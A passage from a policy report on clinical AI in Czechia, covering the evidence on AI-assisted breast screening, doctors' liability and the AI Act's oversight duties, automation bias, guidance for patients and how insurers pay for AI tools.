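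The 99.6 per cent figure counts a medium-risk rating as negative. If only low-risk ratings count as negative, and any visible lesion, even a benign one, counts as a miss, the figure is 96.5 per cent. Radiologists confirmed the results by looking at the same images, not from biopsies or from the women's later health, so a cancer that both they and the tool overlooked would count as a correct negative. Leaving out the 29 disputed examinations probably made the tool look better too, since those are the ones where a doctor most needs a second opinion.

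Kvak and colleagues also published the less favourable results, including a positive predictive value of 14 per cent, and called for tests at more hospitals, using confirmed diagnoses. A single percentage can mislead when it is quoted without the other figures, so a buyer should ask for the sensitivity, the number of cancers it is based on and the number of false alarms.

### From selected images to local patients

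Carebot has also run a test with firmer diagnoses, for which it selected 222 examinations from four screening centres. A biopsy had confirmed cancer in 48 of them. For the other 174, two local radiologists had agreed that there was no cancer, and at least two years of later images typically supported their judgement. Three experienced radiologists read the same set, and the company wanted to show that the tool's sensitivity was no more than seven percentage points below that of any of them. The public registration describes the design but gives no results.

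Adding extra cancers to a test set is sensible, because 222 ordinary screening examinations would contain only one or two. But it inflates the positive predictive value, so the result can't be applied to real screening. A tool with 80 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity would have a positive predictive value of 69 per cent on this set, compared with 4.8 per cent in real screening.

The four-centre test used mammography machines from Hologic and Fujifilm, and the Nový Jičín study used one from GE, so a hospital with a Siemens machine could not rely on either study. *Evaluation of Carebot AI MMG Medical Device for Breast Lesion Detection*, the ClinicalTrials.Veeva registration of an earlier Carebot test, also rules out using the tool on women with breast implants, so a hospital needs another process for them.

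A hospital can fill some of these gaps by testing the tool on its own old images, but the result will be imprecise. A centre that screens 5,000 women a year finds about 31 cancers. If the tool flagged 25 of them, its measured sensitivity would be 81 per cent, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 64 to 91 per cent. Such a test can reveal a tool that fails badly on a particular machine, but several hospitals would have to pool their images to choose between two good tools.

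Updates can also change a tool's results. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one program on the same kind of Norwegian screening data. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, and the older one to 87.1 per cent. Both versions gave that score to about 45 per cent of the cancers that appeared between screenings. This update was an improvement, but the next one may not be. A hospital can check with little effort by rerunning a saved set of old images after every update.

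### Whether doctors decide better

An accurate tool helps only if doctors act differently because of it. The easiest way to study this is to have radiologists read a set of old images with and without AI. One such study, in the European Society of Radiology's *Research Presentation Session* on AI and imaging informatics, reported that AI raised radiologists' sensitivity by 18.7 percentage points and their specificity by 2.6. The set contained unusually many cancers, the radiologists knew nothing else about the patients, and the AI company Gleamer paid for the study. Such gains will probably be smaller in daily practice.

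ESR's *Research Presentation Session* on breast imaging reports data from real screening in Sweden. When the AI gave its highest score, radiologists who saw the score called back 14.4 per cent of women, against 9.4 per cent without AI. They found 77 cancers per 1,000 of these examinations instead of 60, but the share of false positives rose from 3.4 to 6.7 per cent. On low-risk images, the AI reduced false positives. Doctors clearly follow the tool, which helps patients if it is right but can harm them if it is wrong. Doctors may also gradually lose their own skill.

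The largest study of AI in ordinary screening covered 463,094 women at 12 sites in Germany. *PRAIM Studie* reports that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and called back slightly fewer women with AI. But the radiologists chose when to use the AI. If they used it more for certain kinds of patients, or if keener radiologists used it more, some of the difference would not be due to the software.

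There are two small Czech studies of this kind. *Impact of AI-Assisted Mammography Reading on Quality Indicators* compared one screening unit in 2022, without AI, and in 2023, with it. The unit screened just over 4,000 women aged 45 to 69 in each year. The share sent for further examination fell from 5.2 to 3.9 per cent, or 13 fewer women per 1,000. The average across all Czech centres fell only from 6.9 to 6.7 per cent, so a national trend doesn't explain the drop, but a new radiologist or a new habit at the unit might. The unit found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the first year and 5.2 in the second, or about 20 and 21 cancers. With numbers this small, the study can't rule out that the odds of finding a cancer nearly halved or nearly doubled.

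University Hospital Olomouc is running what it presents as the first Czech randomised study of AI in breast screening. It compares one radiologist supported by AI with the usual two radiologists without it. Afzaly, in *Umělá inteligence v mamografickém screeningu*, reported preliminary results for 1,938 women over four months:

| | One radiologist with AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,026 | 912 |
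| Sent for further examination | 19 (1.85%) | 22 (2.41%) |
| Cancers found | 10 | 6 |

Afzaly concludes that one radiologist with AI appears more accurate and efficient, though he treats the cancer figures as only a trend. Even that is too strong for now, because the groups differ by three further examinations and four cancers, and chance alone would often produce differences of this size.

The full trial should be more informative. Syfrah (2025), a website that tracks registered trials, lists a target of 8,000 women and an end date of October 2028. The main outcome is the share of women sent for further examination. The number of cancers found is a secondary outcome, and cancers that appear between screenings aren't listed as an outcome. The trial can therefore show whether AI saves a radiologist's time without causing more needless examinations, but not whether the second radiologist would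 have caught something important.

### What the Swedish trial found

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial with nearly 106,000 women. Its main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Screening is supposed to prevent these cancers, and they tend to be more aggressive, so their number is a better measure of patients' health than the number of tumours found.

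*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the trial's final results in January 2026. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned each woman to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software marked suspicious places and gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

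| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |

The data on cancers found at screening come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises. Radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44 per cent.

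The researchers designed the trial to show that AI was not much worse than standard reading, which they defined as no more than 20 per cent more interval cancers. The AI group had 12 per cent fewer, with a margin of error from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more, so the trial met its target. Lund University announced the results in *AI support in breast cancer screening*, under a headline about fewer missed cancers. The headline is true of the women in the trial, but the difference could be due to chance, so the trial doesn't prove that AI reduces interval cancers. It does show that radiologists can do a lot less reading without a large increase in interval cancers.

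With AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some would have been found then, at a later stage, and finding them early may have spared women harsher treatment. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had unnecessary operations. The European paper leans towards real benefit because most of the additional tumours were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, but a slow-growing, harmless tumour could also fit that description. The next round of screening will help to settle this, because if AI mostly finds cancers earlier, doctors should then find fewer in the women who were screened with it.

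MASAI also didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, which would take many more years. It tested one program, Transpara, used by Swedish radiologists. Its results are a good reason to take AI in screening seriously, but a hospital can't assume they apply to Carebot's tool or any other.

Czech centres cannot yet copy the Swedish procedure because Ministerstvo zdravotnictví's *Doporučený standard pro poskytování screeningu karcinomu prsu a provádění diagnostické mamografie* (2024) requires two radiologists to read every screening mammogram and allows AI only to support them. Czech centres may therefore gain some accuracy from AI, but not the 44 per cent saving, which came from dropping the second reader for most women. The ministry's commission for breast cancer screening was discussing an update of the standard in February 2026, according to its minutes (Ministerstvo zdravotnictví, 2026).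 The Olomouc trial addresses the question the commission would have to answer before letting one radiologist work alone with AI.

### The cost of one more cancer found

Two Czech radiologists still read each image, so the price of the AI adds to existing costs. Suppose a tool costs 50 crowns per examination, or 50,000 crowns per 1,000 women. If radiologists using it found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, as in Sweden, each additional cancer found would cost about 36,000 crowns. If they found 0.2 more, as in the Czech before-and-after study, each would cost 250,000. Fewer further examinations would lower both figures, and more false alarms would raise them. An insurer therefore can't work out the cost per additional cancer found from the licence price alone.

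The largest Czech study of AI on chest X-rays shows how much work it can take to get a result. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Early Detection of Lung Cancer from Chest X-ray* (Kvaková, Kvak and colleagues, 2025) describes a joint programme of Carebot and the drug maker Bristol Myers Squibb in nine Czech hospitals. In the first half of 2025, the software analysed 96,459 X-rays and marked 16,030 as abnormal. Radiologists reviewed these and considered 837 suspicious for cancer in the chest. By the time of the report, doctors had found 54 previously unknown cancers, and a third of the suspicious cases were still unresolved.

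If each review took two minutes, the radiologists spent about ten hours for every new cancer, which may well be worth it. But the study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the 54 cancers the hospitals would have found without AI. The study also does not report how many cancers the software missed among the roughly 80,000 X-rays it passed as normal, so nobody can calculate the software's sensitivity.

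### Czech data that could answer the question

Czechia is unusually well placed to count missed breast cancers because its National Health Information System contains both the record of care that insurers paid for and the national cancer registry. Májek, Kouřil and colleagues (2021), in *Integrace dat v Národním zdravotnickém informačním systému a nové možnosti hodnocení*, linked the two for 664,610 screening mammograms from 2016. Screening found 3,853 cancers, and there were another 799 interval cancers, or 1.2 per 1,000 mammograms. Czech screening therefore had a sensitivity of about 83 per cent before AI, though the researchers warned that their method may slightly overstate it.

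This gives any tool a baseline, provided the comparison uses women of the same age. *Programy screeningu zhoubných nádorů v České republice a jejich výsledky* (Hejcmanová, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent detection rate of 4.5 to 5 cancers per 1,000, well below the 6.2 for 2023. Age probably explains most of the gap. Daneš and Skovajsová's published figures show about 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women aged 45 to 69, and a much higher rate in older women. If a vendor compared a tool's results in older women with the rate for the younger group, the tool would look much more effective than it is.

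Since 1 January 2026 the system has also included a national register of preventive and screening examinations, which officials can link to the cancer registry. *Datové rozhraní pro předávání dat registru mamografického screeningu* (Klimeš, Ngo et al., 2025) explains to software suppliers how to submit mammography data. For every screened woman's data to help evaluate AI, the register would need to record for each examination whether the doctors used AI, which program and version they used, and what result the program gave.

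*Czech Experience* (proLékaře.cz, 2025) reports that some women pay extra for an AI assessment at centres run by Jan Daneš. Their results alone would be poor evidence of whether the tool helps patients. These women may be wealthier or more worried about cancer than other women, and both differences affect how often they have cancer and how early they come in.

The data also arrive slowly. Under the ministry's standard, centres' results for 2023 became available only in February 2025, and interval cancers take another two years to appear.

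Testing a tool is harder outside screening. According to NZIP's *Elektronizace zdravotnictví* (2025), Czech hospitals can already send each other images in a common format, but not the written findings or discharge reports that describe what was wrong with the patient. Suppliers had no duty to follow common standards when they built hospital systems, so the systems are often incompatible. Standard formats are now in law, and hospitals are introducing them gradually. Until they do, someone testing a stroke tool might collect 10,000 brain scans from five hospitals without difficulty, but then have to read 10,000 free-text reports to learn how the patients fared. If a hospital uses closed software, it may also have to pay its supplier to get its own data out.

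The law also sets limits. Ministerstvo zdravotnictví wrote that others may reuse health data only with anonymisation, security and a defined purpose. Anonymisation complicates this kind of research because if a hospital removes everything that identifies a woman from her mammogram, nobody can later find out whether she developed cancer. Somebody has to link the records under a code before handing them over.

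The European Health Data Space (EHDS), an EU regulation on access to health data, should make this more routine. A researcher or company will apply for a permit and analyse the data in a secure environment, without taking them away. Permitted purposes include testing AI. ÚZIS will be the main Czech point for sharing the data. The regulation has been in force since 26 March 2025, but its main rules on reuse apply only from March 2029, too late for the strategy's interim evaluation in 2028.

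The supervised sandboxes planned in the strategy could help sooner. A sandbox with mammograms linked to diagnoses would let an independent body run five competing tools on the same images, which no vendor will do on its own. The images should stay secret, or developers will train their tools on them and the test will lose its value. A sandbox can measure only accuracy, not how doctors and patients fare with a tool in practice.

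### What a shared procedure could demand

The ministry could ask for more or less evidence, and each additional demand adds delay. The delays below are rough estimates for the first three demands, and the last two come from the Olomouc trial and MASAI.

| Demand | What it would reveal | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Published accuracy, with confirmed diagnoses and all exclusions | Tools that look good only in advertising | None if the maker already has the data |
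| Test on old images from several Czech hospitals | Failures on local machines and patients | 3–6 months |
| Comparison of doctors' decisions with and without the tool | Needless examinations, ignored alarms | About a year |
| Randomised trial measuring further examinations | Whether AI itself caused the change | 3 years |
| Randomised trial measuring interval cancers | Effect on patients' health | Nearly 5 years |

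If AI really led to 1.4 more cancers found per 1,000 women, delaying its nationwide use by a year would mean about 1,100 cancers found later. Introducing a tool too soon also carries risks. If it sent just one additional woman in 100 for further examination, it would affect almost 8,000 women a year. Another weakness of long trials is that newer versions of the software may come out before the results do. When MASAI published its final results, the version of Transpara it had tested was no longer the newest.

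A reasonable minimum would depend on what the tool replaces. If two radiologists still read every image, the first two demands should be enough before a hospital starts using the tool, and the comparison of doctors' decisions would be due within the first year. Insurers could collect that evidence while paying for the tool temporarily. If the tool replaces one of the radiologists, a mistake is less likely to be caught, so the ministry should require evidence from randomised trials of that way of working. A new version would only need to be tested again on old images, unless it did noticeably worse.

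Existing bodies could do this for breast screening. The Ministry of Health's standard already lets the screening commission set minimum requirements for AI, and the regional coordinators who inspect each centre, usually once a year, already check which AI program it uses. The ministry has also mentioned a planned competence centre for AI in healthcare, which could do the same for fields that have no such commission.

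The ministry could also measure AI's effect on interval cancers without delaying its introduction. It has promised that AI will read every breast screening image within two years, and most centres had no AI in July 2026. They can't all start on the same day, so the ministry could draw lots for the order and compare centres that already have AI with those still waiting. To detect a fall in interval cancers from 1.2 to about 1.0 per 1,000, it would need roughly 300,000 women in each group, and somewhat more because centres differ from one another. No Czech hospital could find that many, but the country screens nearly 800,000 women a year. The results would probably not come before 2031.

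## Who decides and who is liable when a doctor uses AI

Even an AI tool that does well in trials will miss some tumours. If a doctor relies on it and a patient is harmed, the patient's claim under Czech law is normally against the hospital. The doctor makes the decision but rarely pays the compensation. A claim against the software's maker is harder to prove.

Vojtěch of the health ministry wrote in November on the account adamvojtech86 (2026) that AI should help doctors, not replace them, and that health professionals must always remain responsible for decisions about care. Kajzar wrote on Root.cz that the strategy applies the same principle to legal responsibility. But the strategy cannot determine who pays damages, because those rules are in the Civil Code.

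A doctor employed by a hospital can face disciplinary proceedings at the Czech Medical Chamber and, in serious cases, a criminal trial. The hospital compensates the patient and can then recover money from a negligent doctor, but generally no more than four and a half times the doctor's average monthly earnings. A general practitioner who runs a practice is both the doctor and the provider, and relies on compulsory liability insurance.

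### Human oversight and AI literacy

The AI Act imposes duties on makers and hospitals to ensure that a person decides. The maker of a high-risk system must design it so that users can understand its limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop the system. The design must also help users stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily.

The hospital must follow the AI system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and monitor it. If the hospital controls the input data, it must make sure they are suitable. The people overseeing the system also need authority and support. A radiologist who may overrule a program but has only 30 seconds for each X-ray lacks that support.

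For AI medical devices, these duties begin on 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes a grace period for older products, which appears to cover hospitals as well as makers. A hospital could therefore keep using a program from 2027 without taking on the new duties, as long as the program is unchanged, although systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030.

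Since February 2025, every organisation that uses AI has had a legal duty to address AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly. This includes a clinic whose only AI is Microsoft Copilot. Employers originally had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, as far as they could. Since 27 July 2026, they have had to take measures to support its development but need not guarantee any particular level, under the wording reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

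According to Cuatrecasas, the Commission wanted to remove the duty on employers altogether, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping a softer version. The European Union justified the change by citing the burden on smaller organisations. A hospital that offers its doctors a suitable course has probably done enough to comply, even if some of them learn little from it.

### A missed tumour

Suppose a smoker comes to hospital with a cough. An AI program marks the chest X-ray as normal and the radiologist agrees, but a CT scan nine months later shows lung cancer. To win compensation, the patient must show that the delay caused harm, for example because surgeons could have removed the tumour earlier. The rest of the claim depends on what went wrong.

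| What went wrong | Likely basis of the claim | The hospital's defence |
|---|---|---|
| The tumour was easy to see, but the radiologist hardly looked | Breach of the standard of care | A careful colleague could have missed it too |
| A faulty update made the program skip part of the lungs | Use of a defective thing, section 2936 of the Civil Code | None, once the patient has proved the defect and the harm |
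| Image-cleaning software erased the tumour before the radiologist saw the X-ray | Damage caused by a thing in and of itself, section 2937 | The hospital supervised the software properly |

The first version is the most likely to reach a court. Šustek and Šolc (2025), in *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, explain that under Czech law a doctor's liability depends on whether the doctor worked correctly, not on whether the diagnosis was right. Care must follow scientific knowledge and recognised procedures, respect the individual patient, and take account of the circumstances and of what was objectively possible. A radiologist who had no AI has not broken this standard, because no rule requires its use.

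The program's negative result does not excuse the radiologist. If a specialist should have recognised that the result was wrong, Šustek and Šolc treat the error as a breach of the standard of care. If the radiologist could not reasonably have recognised it, Šustek and Šolc would apply section 2937.

That test works well for the software that erased the tumour, because the radiologist never had a chance to see it. It works less well for a tumour so faint that both the program and a careful radiologist missed it. The radiologist would probably have missed it even without the program, so it is hard to argue that the program caused the harm. Some Czech lawyers also doubt that section 2937 covers things used in treating a patient. Šustek and Šolc answer that the section clearly applies if the head of an X-ray tube falls on someone during an examination.

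Lawyers at PRK Partners, writing for Chambers, expect section 2936 to be the main rule instead. It makes a hospital pay for harm from a defective device even if the hospital did nothing wrong. Patients would like this rule best, but Šustek and Šolc expect it to apply rarely because a wrong answer does not prove a defect. A sharp rise in misses would be strong evidence of a defect, but the patient would need the hospital's monitoring records to show that rise.

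Under any of these rules, the outcome of the case may depend on records. When the AI Act's duties begin, hospitals will have to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. In the example, the cancer came to light after nine months, so a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period might have deleted the evidence. Hospitals should keep the logs for several years, together with the program's version and its original output.

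Different rules apply to administrative AI. If a scheduling program loses a patient's follow-up appointment, the hospital may be liable under the rule on damage caused by its operations, unless it took all reasonable care. Czech courts have excluded medical treatment itself from that rule since the 1990s.

### Recovering the money from the vendor

A hospital that has compensated the patient can try to recover the money from the vendor. PRK Partners' lawyers recommend that the contract specify which errors the vendor pays for and up to what amount. Without such a clause, the vendor of a learning system could argue that it no longer controls what the system has learned.

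If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees of 500,000 crowns and the patient wins 5 million, the hospital or its insurer pays the remaining 4.5 million. The lawyers also warn that older insurance policies may not expressly cover AI, so hospitals should ask their insurer about this before any patient is affected. Hospitals that borrow a program for free also need to settle liability limits and insurance cover.

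### The maker and the new product liability rules

The patient can also sue the maker. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, the maker must pay for harm caused by a defect even if it was not careless. The directive also covers products that a hospital uses in treatment, whereas some Czech legal commentators interpret the current rules as covering only products that consumers use themselves.

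A hospital that writes its own program may count as its maker, as may a company that substantially modifies someone else's.

The patient still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but a court can ease that burden. It can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses or has broken mandatory safety rules. It can also presume a defect if the product is so complex that proof is excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. Machine learning is an obvious candidate for this last rule, though no Czech court has had the chance to apply it. Šustek and Šolc expect the directive to help little with medical AI because the burden of proof stays with the patient, but given these rules, they may be too pessimistic.

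A separate proposed directive on AI liability would have made it easier to prove fault, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Czech patients lost little, because Czech providers treat most patients under a contract, and the directive would not have covered contractual liability.

Member states must put the new product liability rules into national law by 9 December 2026. The Czech industry ministry sent the government an amendment to the Civil Code on 23 December 2025 (epravo.cz, *Problematické aspekty změn v úpravě odpovědnosti za škodu způsobenou vadou výrobku*, 2026). The government approved it only in August (Mikešová, *Do občanského zákoníku míří novinka*, 2026), which left both chambers of parliament and the president less than four months before the deadline. Readers can check whether it is in force by looking for a 2026 amendment to section 2939 and the sections after it.

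If the amendment is late, a patient cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company. Czech courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows. They could probably treat software as a product, since the Civil Code already counts intangible things as movable property, but would find it harder to add the directive's new presumptions about proof. A patient who lost money because of the delay might have a claim against the state.

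The new rules also cover only products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Oprava směrnice Evropského parlamentu a Rady (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected this date by one day. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. So if a hospital installed a program in June 2026 and it missed a tumour in 2028, the old rules would normally apply, unless a later update had changed the program enough for it to count as a new product.

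### When the doctor overrules a correct warning

If the program marks the tumour but the radiologist dismisses the warning as a shadow from a rib, the patient has to show that the radiologist fell below the standard of care. The rules on the maker's liability and on defective things do not apply, because the program worked.

A radiologist can dismiss a warning without being careless, provided they looked at the marked spot and had a sound reason for rejecting the warning. In the earlier screening example, about 95 of every 100 warnings were false, so dismissing one was usually right.

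If a doctor ignores a correct AI warning, the patient's case becomes easier to argue. An expert would otherwise have to persuade the judge that a careful doctor would have noticed the tumour, but now the file may contain an image in which the AI drew a box around it. According to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), ignoring a correct AI finding can make a radiologist in the United States seem more liable, while jurors may be more forgiving if the AI also missed the problem. Czech judges decide such cases without a jury, but they and their expert witnesses also know the patient's outcome when they assess the doctor's decision.

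Fear of such cases could lead doctors to follow every warning. The tool in the screening example flags about 104 women per 1,000, whereas Czech centres recently called back about 67 per 1,000. If radiologists called back every flagged woman and nobody else, about 30,000 more women a year would have further examinations, nearly all of them unnecessarily.

A short note of the reason for dismissing a warning would protect both doctor and patient. A centre that screens 5,000 women a year would have about 500 false warnings to dismiss. If the radiologist took 20 seconds to choose each reason from a list, the notes would take less than three hours a year.

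### Checking costs time, and trust costs skill

Kajzar objected to the ministry's principle, arguing that full checking saves no time, while uncritical trust erodes judgement. For example, a radiologist who reads 60 chest X-rays at two minutes each needs 120 minutes. Also looking at the program's results for 10 seconds per X-ray would raise the total to 130 minutes. If the program marks 48 as normal and the radiologist spends only half a minute on each of those and reads the other 12 as before, the work takes 50 minutes, but the radiologist is relying mostly on the program for those 48 patients.

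The objection is weaker where two doctors used to do the work. In the Swedish screening trial, AI greatly reduced radiologists' reading, although at least one still looked at every image. Chest X-rays usually have only one reader, so there is no second reading to drop. AI can be worth using even if it saves no time. *Rozbor české knihy o AI ve zdravotnictví očima praktika* (Kajzar) describes how a doctor uses a program that reads ECGs as a second pair of eyes, for example to spot subtle disorders in how the heart conducts electrical signals.

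There is good experimental evidence that doctors trust AI too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct grade about 80 per cent of the time and very experienced ones 82 per cent. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 20 and 46 per cent. Long experience gave only partial protection, though the radiologists may have been less careful because no real patients were at risk.

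The best-known evidence on whether doctors lose skill after working with AI comes from four Polish centres that introduced it for finding polyps in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done there without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 to 22.4 per cent of 648. This is a drop of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5.

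Hronová (2026), in *Lékaři kvůli AI ztrácí schopnost diagnostikovat nemoci, ukázala studie*, reported that a first study had proved that doctors lose skills because of AI. If that refers to the Polish study, "proved" is too strong. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after AI arrived, from 795 to 1,382, so fatigue could explain at least part of the drop. Three months is also a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill. They may instead have paid less attention on days without AI.

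Hronová also mentions an expert who thinks losing the skill might not matter. One argument for this is that doctors have safely given up other skills once machines became better at them. But a doctor needs this skill to notice when the program has failed and to do the work without it. If the skill fades, a rule that leaves every decision to the doctor will protect patients less over time, while the doctor's responsibility stays the same.

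### What the guideline on due care would have to settle

The promised guideline on due care will help doctors only if it gives definite answers to questions like these:

- **Which outputs must the doctor check, and how?** For a chest X-ray, the answer could be to look at the whole image before opening the program's result. For a dictated report, it could be to check every medicine and dose.
- **How much time does the doctor need?** A hospital should not be able to demand full checking and also set a pace that makes it impossible.
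- **What goes into the record?** The two conflicting instructions in the existing clinical guideline need a single replacement, which should also cover dismissed warnings.
- **How do doctors keep their skill?** They could read a set number of cases each month without AI and compare their results with earlier ones.
- **When may a doctor consult a general chatbot?** Šustek and Šolc compare it to an internet search, permissible but at the doctor's own risk. The ministry should make clear whether it agrees.
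- **When does working without AI become a mistake?** As AI enters professional recommendations, Šustek and Šolc expect that failing to use it will sometimes breach the standard of care. If AI really reads every screening mammogram within two years, this question will soon be practical.

The guideline should also identify which uses are new medical methods rather than improvements to old ones. Under Act 373/2011, a provider may test a new method only under a protocol that the ministry has approved. Doctors who follow the protocol have a strong legal defence. Between 2012 and mid-2025, the ministry approved only four such projects, none directly about AI. Robotic surgery with more independent AI might need this approval, while software that only sharpens an image probably would not.

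A rule for mammograms will not suit heart traces, so medical societies would have to add the details for each specialty.

### What patients should know

In its 2026 guide for patients, SÚKL explains that a certified AI tool is much like any other medical equipment. The patient's general consent to care usually covers it, but the patient has a right to a clear explanation of what the doctor is using and why. If AI records and transcribes the conversation, the doctor must tell the patient beforehand, and the patient may have a say. Separate consent makes more sense for experimental tools, and PRK Partners' lawyers report that experts are discussing it for at least those tools.

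The guide suggests asking whether the tool is certified, how it helps this patient, and who checks the result. These are good questions, although a certificate does not show that a tool improves health. The guide wrongly puts the use of AI in radiology at more than 89 per cent. It cites the ministry's February survey, but the survey's slides give 82.9 per cent.

From December 2027, the AI Act will require organisations to tell people when certain high-risk AI systems are used to make or support decisions about them. This duty covers listed uses such as emergency triage, but not medical devices as such. A patient whose X-ray was read by an AI program must therefore still rely on Czech health law.

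Patients need more information if they are paying for the AI themselves. A woman deciding whether to pay extra for an AI reading of her mammogram should know that radiologists will examine her images anyway. She should also know how many cancers the tool misses, how often it raises a false alarm, and what happens if it disagrees with the radiologists. If she declines and the radiologists miss a tumour, the hospital is not liable just because AI wasn't used. A hospital that charges her for the AI reading must carry it out properly, but does not guarantee that she is healthy.

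Many people ask a chatbot before they see a doctor. Volný, the minister's adviser, told the University of Ostrava that about a fifth of the questions people ask language models worldwide are about health. SÚKL warns patients not to use chatbots to diagnose themselves without a doctor, or to start, change or stop treatment. In an emergency they should call 155 or 112. A chatbot may invent a study, agree with a patient's mistaken belief, or suggest so many possible illnesses that the patient becomes needlessly afraid. It also can't examine the patient and usually lacks their full medical history.

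According to the guide, nobody vouches for the medical quality of a chatbot's advice. A patient who followed it without seeing a doctor would have no hospital to sue and would have to prove that the chatbot was defective. SÚKL recommends that patients bring the chatbot's answer to their doctor to start a conversation, without pressing for a particular test. The doctor can use the answer to learn quickly what the patient is afraid of. The ministry's new website also covers the risks of self-diagnosis, Brejlová reported.

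### Training for health workers

Czech doctors do not have to study AI in their postgraduate specialist training. Hospitals must support AI literacy and instruct staff in the devices they use, but neither duty requires a common course for doctors.

Volný admits that the courses on offer depend largely on individual initiative. The University of Ostrava's medical faculty was the first in Czechia and Slovakia to set up a department of AI, and in February 2026 it organised a full-day seminar for medical students from both countries. IPVZ, the institute that trains doctors after their degree, also has an AI department and runs courses. ČSAIM, the medical society for AI, is preparing a half-day lecture and practical seminar for general practitioners in the Moravian-Silesian Region, many of whom, Volný says, don't know which tools exist.

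In Ministerstvo zdravotnictví's *Národní průzkum MZd* (2026), practical workshops were the most popular kind of training, followed by short online modules (17.7 per cent of answers), law and ethics (15.5 per cent), training for "AI ambassadors" who would help colleagues at their own workplace (14.8 per cent), and data and cybersecurity (14.1 per cent). Staff clearly want to see the tools working, but a workshop run by a vendor is likely to show mostly cases that its tool gets right.

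Kajzar wants training to teach doctors to recognise the limits of a model's data, notice fabricated output, and explain to patients why an AI assistant they used was wrong. Doctors could practise the second skill in a workshop that mixes wrong AI suggestions with right ones, as Dratsch and colleagues did in their experiment, and then learn how often they followed a wrong one. By repeating the exercise every year, the hospital could also check whether its human oversight still works.

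## How insurers pay for AI and how the ministry wants to change it

Czech public insurers pay separately for only one service that relies on AI, an eye test for people with diabetes. VZP, the largest insurer, introduced it in 2022 with its own billing codes instead of waiting for the state to add it to the official list. The health ministry wants to create a faster route to payment for other tools.

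### The ordinary route to payment

Insurers pay for health procedures, not for software. Somebody first has to turn the use of a program into a procedure, such as "AI-assisted reading of a chest X-ray", and get it through five steps:

1. A medical society usually proposes the procedure to the ministry. It describes what staff do, how long it takes, and which equipment and materials they need. A vendor therefore needs doctors who are willing to argue for its product.
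2. A working group at the ministry, which includes insurers and providers, examines the proposal and its likely cost. The ministry then decides.
3. The ministry adds the procedure to the list of health procedures, a decree that gives it a five-digit code and a number of points. The points stand for the cost of staff, materials, equipment and overheads. New versions of the list normally take effect on 1 January.
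4. The payment decree sets the value of a point in crowns for the coming year, along with limits on what insurers pay.
5. The provider agrees with each insurer that it may bill the code. A hospital that treats patients of all seven insurers has to reach seven agreements.

If the AI-assisted reading were worth 50 points and each point 1.20 crowns, a hospital would get 60 crowns per X-ray, as long as it stayed within its limits. The number of points stays the same until the ministry amends the list. If the vendor halved its price in the meantime, the hospital would keep the difference, and if the vendor raised it, the hospital would lose money on every X-ray.

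Insurers and providers negotiate every year before the Ministry of Health (Ministerstvo zdravotnictví) writes the payment decree. In the talks for 2026, they agreed in only 3 of 15 areas of care (gynaecologists, dentists and pharmacies), according to the explanatory report on the draft decree (*Důvodová zpráva*). The ministry therefore set the terms for hospitals and radiology itself in Decree 432/2025, although insurers and radiology providers had written a joint proposal.

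An insurer and a provider can still agree on other terms. The Czech Medical Chamber's (ČLK) commentary on the insurer ČPZP's contracts, *Stanovisko ČLK k dodatkům ČPZP 2026*, describes bonuses beyond the decree for general practitioners who train young colleagues, provide preventive care or carry out rapid tests. An insurer could reward the use of a proven AI tool in the same way without waiting for the ministry, but the bonus would apply only to patients it insures.

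The decree can also penalise doctors for acting on AI findings. In most areas of care, it limits the cost of the examinations that a provider orders from others. For every half per cent above the limit, the insurer deducts 2.5 per cent of the excess, usually up to 40 per cent of the excess. If AI warnings lead a practice to order more CT scans, and this raises its total to 560,000 crowns against a limit of 500,000, it is 12 per cent over and could lose 24,000 crowns, even if all the warnings were right.

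### The fixed payment for a hospital stay

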